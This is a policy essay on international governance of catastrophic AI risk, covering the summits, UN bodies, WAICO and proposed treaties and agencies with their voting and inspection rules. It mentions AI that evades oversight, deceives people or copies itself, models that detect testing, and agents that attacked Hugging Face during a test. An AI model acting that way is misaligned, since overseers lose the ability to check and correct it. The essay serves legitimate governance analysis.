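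The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), by a Beijing research group under Yi Zeng, covers 40 countries. Six of them (France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) had taken part in all five of the government initiatives it lists. Two of the five concern military AI and one is a meeting, though the World Internet Conference describes them as the key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. Twenty of the 40 countries had signed both the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which deal with frontier AI. Fifteen had taken part in none of the five initiatives. They include Norway and Finland, whose leaders launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, so a country's absence from early talks does not show that it will stay uninterested.

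The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and several countries created them after the Bletchley summit. The network began with nine countries and the European Union. Kenya was the only African member, and China was not a member.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four summits provide the best record of how governments have discussed catastrophic risk. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* describes it as a meeting led by Britain and the United States and attended by China and a small number of other countries. The 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the group was not purely Western.

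| Summit | Who signed the main text | What the text says about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Describes severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries, including China, without the United States or Britain | Praises the earlier safety summits but does not mention catastrophe |
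| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Makes secure and trusted AI one of seven themes |

At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on the first day, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Of the four texts, the ministers' statement is the most specific about loss of control, since it mentions models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. Companies also promised to write safety frameworks for their most capable systems. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI was among them, although China's government did not sign the declaration.

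The Paris summit of February 2025 (a different meeting from the one that produced the Paris declaration of November 2026) covered a broader subject. In the statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity, such as AI-generated falsehoods. Britain refused to sign, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security (RUSI, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*). The United States also refused, which observers attributed partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

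The New Delhi summit was the first of these summits in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). More than 100 countries sent representatives (*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, 2026). India's government first announced 88 endorsements of the summit's declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* breaks down into 86 countries and two organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. The declaration opens by stating that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (NewsX, *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*). The other themes include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

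### Whether wider attendance pushed safety off the agenda

The warnings of catastrophe faded as the number of signatories rose from 28 to 86. People who prefer a small group could take this as evidence that bringing in more countries dilutes a safety agenda, and what governments of the Global South say about AI gives that view some support. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with the AI strategies of 13 countries. All 13 strategies heavily emphasised development. Six gave safety little attention, and those that gave it more dealt mostly with near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy and lost jobs. The risks of increasingly capable frontier systems received little attention in any of these sources.

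But the G7 also dropped the subject of safety, and its membership did not change, so a longer guest list can't be the only reason the summits did. Kraus (2025) found in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 never uses the word "safety". According to Brookings, the leaders' texts in 2026 did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for getting developers to report how they manage risks, although the leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents.

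American policy is a better explanation. The Biden administration helped lead the Bletchley summit, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the one in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Chesterman notes that within two years of Bletchley, Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI safety institutes. Governments that hoped for American investment or cooperation had less reason to press the issue of safety.

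The hosts' choices also mattered. France had named its meeting the "AI Action Summit" in 2024, before the American election, and many attendees thought it was more of a trade show than a forum for managing AI, Chesterman writes. India wanted to show what AI could do for development. A host chooses the title and programme and usually writes the first draft, which settles much of the agenda before most guests arrive.

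Four summits are too few to separate these causes, because the host, the guest list and American policy all changed at about the same time. Wider attendance probably made access and development more prominent. It is less likely to have removed catastrophic risk from the agenda, since India, Brazil and three African countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which named that risk. The Call for Control, whose first signatories included Kenya and South Africa, also shows that a mixed group can return to the subject after serious incidents.

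Both frontier states signed the text agreed at the New Delhi summit, which had not happened at Seoul or Paris. They may have signed only because the text required little of them. The agreement had wide participation but was shallow, in the sense used by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom.

### The United Nations track

While the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, the UN was setting up its own forums. In September 2024, its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The High-level Advisory Body had also proposed a global fund for AI, but the members only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious.

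The General Assembly set up both forums in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The UN Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Membership must be balanced by region and gender, and no more than two members may have the same nationality or employer. The United States and China can therefore have at most four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies build almost all frontier AI. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

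The Panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel publishes an annual report on the evidence and can also issue shorter briefs, as it did after the Hugging Face attack. It covers only non-military AI and does not tell governments which policies to adopt. It has no power to inspect companies or demand their data.

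The Panel is some evidence that broad participation doesn't have to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda. Its members come from every region, and they have warned about loss of control more plainly than the Paris summit did. However, they are scientists and other experts who speak for themselves, and forty diplomats with instructions from their governments might not have agreed to the same wording.

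The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum for governments, first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. In an interview for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador called the Dialogue the first UN platform for discussing AI governance. The other co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, said that developing countries feared falling so far behind that they might never catch up.

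All 193 UN members could attend the Dialogue, so no government depended on being invited. But they had nothing to decide there, because Resolution 79/325 provides for a non-binding summary by the co-chairs, not a negotiated agreement. Before the meeting, Ressa said that the UN could deal with AI, and then asked, "will its Member States move?"

### Why being present is not the same as having influence

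Kenya has taken part in more of these talks than almost any other country that builds no frontier AI. It signed the summit statements at Bletchley and Seoul, joined the network of safety institutes as its only African member, attended the 2026 G7 summit as a guest, and joined the Call for Control. Yet none of this gives its government a right to examine an unreleased American model or to object to a training run. Kenya's participation also does little for Africa's other 53 countries.

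Small delegations have trouble keeping up. In 2026, governments discussed AI in New Delhi, Évian, Geneva, New York and Paris, among other places. If a conference splits into five simultaneous drafting groups, a delegation of two people can follow two of them and learns about the other three afterwards. Delegations also have a lot to read. In a survey in early 2024, 44 UN bodies reported 50 documents on AI governance. The number of AI standards from four international standards bodies rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body. Technical standards may define what counts as an adequate test, so a country that can't follow them misses some of the most important decisions.

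Many countries also lack technical staff. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how large technology companies in rich countries hire researchers away from them by offering higher salaries and better equipment. By July 2025, only about 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy. A government without one has to work out its position while responding to a text that others have drafted.

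Richer countries are short of expertise too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reviewed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier risks. Most were fairly well organised on paper but weaker at evaluating systems and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed experts about what holds back preparation for such risks. Adding seats at international talks would not remove any of the main obstacles they named: governments do not treat preparation as a priority, lack legal authority and technical knowledge, and have conflicting interests.

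The High-level Advisory Body estimated that closing the worst gaps in training and access to computers would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of what private investors put into AI in 2023. One UN development fund's digital programme had by then paid for a single project, worth $250,000. The World Internet Conference reports that, relative to average incomes, AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed countries.

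Access to models may be the hardest obstacle, because money alone does not solve it. Anyone with enough computers can test a downloadable model, but only the developer can let outsiders test a closed model before release. Britain and the United States have arranged such access for their institutes with some leading companies. A country without it has to trust what the companies or other governments choose to tell it, and may then vote on whether a system is dangerous without having seen the evidence.

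Finally, influence depends on who writes the text. The High-level Advisory Body found that the main initiatives gave little space to subjects that some regions considered priorities, such as access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has an advisory panel with representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, but a separate team under Bengio writes it. This arrangement is a sensible way to protect a scientific report from political pressure, but it would not suit a treaty, because the countries that only commented would have to obey rules that others had drafted.

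Even a country that helps write the text has limited influence if a powerful state can ignore it. At the 2025 Paris summit, the refusal of one country with frontier AI companies to sign probably mattered more than the signatures of dozens of countries without them. The World Internet Conference blames weak participation partly on major countries' ability to dominate an agenda and then withdraw from it.

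### What has helped

Hosting a meeting gives a country more influence than attending one. India focused the New Delhi summit on access to AI and its benefits, and got the United States and China to endorse the result. A host more worried about catastrophe could focus its summit on that risk instead. But few poor countries can afford a summit of that size, and a host can't make its guests accept strict rules.

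Countries with small delegations can share the work by agreeing on a common position beforehand. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives its 55 members a starting point for one. Latin America has no comparable framework, and Ebner and colleagues think political uncertainty, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology companies make a binding regional agreement unlikely soon. They recommend starting with non-binding statements about the risks. A common position can also constrain members. The African strategy contains little about loss of control, so a member that worries more about it would have to persuade the others first.

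Open selection has widened the pool of experts. More than 1,800 people from 128 countries were nominated for the High-level Advisory Body, which consulted over 2,000 people before it reported. The Scientific Panel goes further by allowing at most two members per nationality, which prevents the countries with the most AI researchers from filling most of the seats.

Joint testing gives a country experience that it can't get by signing declarations. Members of the network of safety institutes have tested the same AI systems and compared their methods in several exercises, including one on AI agents. An earlier exercise covered several languages, including Swahili, so Kenya contributed something that the larger institutes could not easily have supplied. The network could include more countries without giving them a company's most sensitive information, for example by starting with downloadable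 models. Ebner and colleagues likewise found that experts considered cooperation most feasible on training, incident reporting and shared definitions of risk, which do not require sharing secrets.

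## Proposed institutions and who would decide in them

The main proposals for AI institutions differ in who would have the power to stop a company when something has gone wrong, which is when a seat in an institution matters most. An international agency could set safety standards and check that companies meet them. A treaty could prohibit superintelligence. Governments could pool their most dangerous research in a joint project, or work through the cooperation organisation that China founded in July 2026. A tiered scheme would admit every state but leave urgent decisions to a small council.

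| Design | Members | Who votes | Who inspects | What non-frontier states give and get | If a frontier state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and verification agency | Probably all UN members | Still open; perhaps an elected board | Agency staff | They open sites to inspection and get test results and expertise | Its companies go unchecked |
| Treaty prohibiting superintelligence (MIRI's draft) | Any state | The United States and China, each with a veto | Inspectors from both countries, and a technical body | They give up large training runs and some research, and get protection and supervised chips | The ban soon fails |
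| Joint research project | States that pay or bring expertise | Member states | Members' own staff inside the project | They pay, give up rival projects and get a share of the results | The project becomes one more competitor |
| China's cooperation organisation | Any state; 38 founders | Undefined in June 2026 | Nobody, so far | They give little and get training and access to AI | It carries on, with no hold over that state |
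| Tiered scheme | All states | All members on general rules, a small council on urgent cases | Agency staff | They accept the council's decisions and help to elect it | Its companies go unchecked |

### A standards and verification agency

The leaders who signed the September Call for Control did not propose voting rules for the institution they wanted UN members to explore. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are two obvious models for an AI agency.

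The IAEA has about 180 members, but a board of 35 makes most of the decisions about inspections. The board picks 13 of its members largely for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all members elects the other 22. These rules give the most capable countries a permanent place on the board but no veto. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. But the board cannot impose sanctions itself, and the two frontier AI states, the United States and China, both have vetoes in the Security Council. An AI agency built the same way could embarrass either country but could not punish it, because either could veto sanctions.

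Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has ever demanded one, perhaps because a search that finds nothing would humiliate the accuser. The organisation has still achieved a lot. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023, and later that year Russia failed to win re-election to the council. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

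Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and test a sample for nerve gas, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model is safe, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. Glenn (2026), a futurist who chairs a panel on artificial general intelligence for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, adds that uranium, unlike AI, cannot rewrite its own code. He recommends a quick study of whether a UN agency for AI is feasible, and an observatory that would warn all member states about dangerous developments.

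The UN climate panel, the IPCC, is a model for agreeing on the facts. Scientists write its reports, and its 195 member governments approve the main summary line by line. An oil exporter cannot easily disown a sentence it has approved, but it can insist on softening the sentence before approving it. A full round of reports takes five to seven years, which is far too slow for AI. The UN Scientific Panel on AI can move faster because its experts speak for themselves rather than for governments. Its harder problem is getting evidence, because most of the evidence about an unreleased model belongs to the developer, whereas climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission.

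### A treaty prohibiting superintelligence

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to go beyond standards and ban superintelligent AI now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft such a ban, using parts of the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

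MIRI's version is much more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the working limits concern the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

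- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

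In the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council, though they could add others. Each could veto anything the technical body decided. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could amend the treaty without them. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can keep up with the technology. They compare the council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the comparison is weak because that board has 35 members, none of whom has a veto.

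Non-frontier states would have to register their AI chips, ban certain research and admit inspectors. In return they would get protection from superintelligence and permission to use powerful chips under supervision, and the council's members would fund the regular budget. Countries that refused to join would get no such chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it.

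That threat might work against a small country, but nobody could safely carry it out against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs both the United States and China from the start, and nearly all other countries soon afterwards.

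The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows what a bargain between unequal members can achieve. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. The other members give up the right to build them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but four more countries now have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which left. Many of the other parties resent the lack of disarmament, and in 2017 more than 120 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

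MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in that the frontier states would give up superintelligence too, but its amendment process is less fair. An NPT amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, whereas under the draft a country such as Kenya would have to accept any change the United States and China agreed on or leave the treaty. The draft would also have to prevent proliferation more reliably than the NPT has. The world has survived four additional nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

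Taiwan is an awkward case for any treaty, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. It has never been able to join the IAEA as a separate member, yet it admits the agency's inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### Checking that states comply

Inspectors would start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few factories can make them. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and finding existing ones through supply records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

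Counting chips is not enough, because training methods improve. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need four years to reach 10²⁴. But better methods have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three every year. Four more years at that rate would cut them by a factor of 81, and 16 hidden chips could finish the training in 18 days. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes training more efficient, although they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea.

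Checking compliance with a research ban is much harder than inspecting a data centre, so the draft proposes monitoring the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice if they disappear into a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which inspectors can also look for. It also predicts that AI will take over much of the research, and inspectors cannot learn much from interviewing staff who no longer do the work.

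Part of the plan is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training. They suggested connecting chips with slow cables, which are fast enough to run a finished model but not to train one. Since then, AI has come to write most of its developers' new code, and OpenAI's agents have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Inspectors would now also have to monitor what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more intrusive. The July attack on Hugging Face is another reason to monitor them, because the agents that carried it out were taking a test, and slow cables would not necessarily have stopped them.

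AI companies would dislike on-site inspectors, but other industries accept them. In the United States, the nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless an inspector is present.

### A joint research project

Governments could do dangerous research together instead of forbidding it. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Each of its 25 member states has one vote in its council, though the richer ones pay more. In 2023 Miotti and two colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI and would share the benefits among its members. Glenn suggests a milder version, with joint facilities for the riskiest work.

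A joint project would remove the pressure to cut corners in order to beat a rival. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, publishes its results, which give nobody power over anyone else, but an AI project would have to keep its work secret from the world. It might also have to keep the work from some of its own members, since a scientist who took home a copy of the model could start a rival project. If a frontier state stayed out, the project would be another competitor in the race. If both frontier states took part, they would supply most of the chips and researchers, and a country with one vote might find it hard to contradict them.

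A promise to share the benefits would also be hard to enforce, because whoever physically controlled a superintelligence could break the promise. Scher and colleagues also object that an international team would not know how to give advanced AI the right goals, because nobody knows yet. They would consider a carefully monitored global project only at the end of the halt.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

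The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these designs that governments have founded. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as outside the UN system. By November China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). The ministry was still talking about getting the organisation up and running.

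WAICO appeals to governments because it places few demands on its members. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the planned organisation with 14 other AI bodies and agreements, and finds that no existing organisation combines membership open to any state, no test of political values and a focus on development. Western-led groups tend to admit countries that share their values and to concentrate on rights and safety. A government that is not democratic, or does not want its democratic credentials discussed, may prefer WAICO.

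According to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the organisation's aims include promoting safe AI and "increasing access to AI technologies and services". But China's foreign ministry says it will focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South, not on inspections. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 shared these equally, each would get fewer than 40.

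It is less clear who will be in charge of WAICO. In June, Guey and colleagues gave the plan one point out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The signing has since supplied a charter and a list of members. If China pays most of the budget and hosts the staff, it may have more influence than its vote alone would give it. At the opening conference António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but the United States, whose participation matters most, would still be absent because it rejects international schemes to govern AI. WAICO could help to spread safety standards among its members, but at present it has no way to stop a dangerous project in California or Shanghai.

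Joining does not have to mean choosing a side. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO and also signed the Call for Control.

### Small councils, universal membership and shared benefits

A tiered scheme is meant to combine the speed of a small group with the consent of a large one. Glenn proposes a UN framework convention, a general treaty that governments can add more detailed rules to later. Low-risk systems would only have to meet standards, while riskier ones would need licences. The World Internet Conference report also recommends putting the UN at the centre. The hardest question is how to divide votes between the countries that build frontier AI and everyone else, and neither proposal settles it.

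The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, is a good model for how countries could make these decisions. Its members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers if two-thirds of them vote to do so, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The new limit binds every member without another round of ratification. This means that neither group can impose a limit on the other and no single country can block one.

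The protocol also gave countries incentives to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with outsiders, developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. China and India stayed out at first but joined in 1991 and 1992, after the others had agreed to create the fund. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol, and the world has stopped producing nearly all the chemicals it originally covered.

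A treaty on superintelligent AI would be harder to achieve than the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence. The United States, the largest producer of those chemicals, wanted that treaty but does not want one for AI. Trade restrictions on chips would also have little effect on the United States, which designs them.

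The idea of paying for restraint still applies. A 1% levy on what Anthropic alone now spends on computing would raise about $400 million a year, enough to meet the UN advisory body's lowest estimate of the cost of closing the worst gaps in training and access to computers. Poor countries could spend the money on AI tools for hospitals or on their own testing laboratories. However, a fund that depended on frontier AI spending would give its recipients a reason to oppose a halt in development, so a fixed contribution from rich governments would be safer.

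Non-frontier states could also get a practical way to refuse, which would be more useful to them than money. Scher and colleagues mention, as options they left out of their draft, moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, or making chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Norway could gain this power by hosting the data centres, or Brazil by being one of the governments that renew the licences. For that reason, the frontier states are unlikely to agree unless they distrust each other even more than they distrust the third countries.

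### One warning under two designs

Suppose governments have agreed to treat the ability to do AI research without human help as a danger threshold, and a company in California reports that a model it is training has reached it.

Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments would hear about the model at once, because the technical body must tell both everything it learns. The technical body could order a pause the same day. Its director could also immediately lower the limit on training runs everywhere, but the new limit would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The American government could also veto the pause. The draft would not entitle Kenya to hear about the model, though the director could tell other members or the public if that might reduce the chance of extinction.

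Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, if Kenya's government heard a rumour about an American company, it could ask the United States for an explanation. The United States would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Kenya could then request an inspection, and if the council approved it, inspectors would have access within 24 hours. But the United States would be one of the council's two members, and both would have to approve, so it could block the inspection. The proposal adapts this procedure from the chemical weapons treaty but reverses the treaty's most important rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

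A tiered agency could handle the same case differently. Its council might have 15 seats, with five permanent seats for the countries most important to frontier AI and ten that all members fill through elections held by region. The company would have to tell the agency within 24 hours that its model had crossed the threshold, and the agency's director could immediately order a pause. By Wednesday every member government would know about the crossing, but would have no technical details that could help anyone copy the model. The pause would continue until 12 of the 15 council members voted to lift it, so the five permanent members would need the support of at least seven others. Kenya might not be on the council, but it would have helped choose Africa's members.

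Both designs could stop the training within about a day, but they differ in who could restart it. With the tiered agency, an American president who wanted the company to continue would have to persuade other countries or openly break the rules, so a government that expects to want an exception would probably prefer MIRI's version. The tiered agency would have no police to stop a president who broke the rules. Under either design, the order would have to cover use of the half-trained model as well as further training, or the company could keep running it to do research.

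### Feasibility, concentrated power and cheating

All the stricter designs face the obvious objection that the United States will not join them. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for their treaty today, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become possible only in a crisis. Companies are another obstacle because, as Chesterman observes, they tend to oppose any specific proposal.

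Supporters answer that frightened leaders will have no time to write a treaty, so someone should draft one in advance. Scher and colleagues also list smaller steps governments could take first, such as setting up hotlines, sharing the locations of large data centres and paying for research on verification. The new US–China channel for reporting AI incidents is a start. But the attack on Hugging Face was already a warning, and it had not led to any inspections four months later, although two declarations had followed from it.

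Even if the frontier states did join, an institution able to stop superintelligence would be dangerous if misused, because it would have information on where the world's chips were, who the leading researchers were and what they were working on. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse this, but reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. That is a good reason to prefer some treaty to none, but it does not justify giving two governments all the votes, because they could agree to lift the ban for themselves and keep it for everyone else. One remedy would be to let the small council tighten the limits quickly, but require a majority of all members to loosen them.

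Governments worry most about cheating, because a country that kept its promise could lose everything to one that did not. A country that cheated with a large secret project would risk exposure. If each of 500 employees had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that nobody did would be 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. With only 20 employees, it would be about 90%. MIRI's draft would make reports more likely by offering whistleblowers and their families asylum.

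Military data centres are another weak point, since Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks there to protect state secrets. An army that replaced most of its researchers with AI agents would need few employees and could hide the chips on a base. Inspectors might still notice the electricity use or see the cooling equipment in satellite images, but they couldn't tell from either whether the machines were running a logistics program or training a superintelligence.
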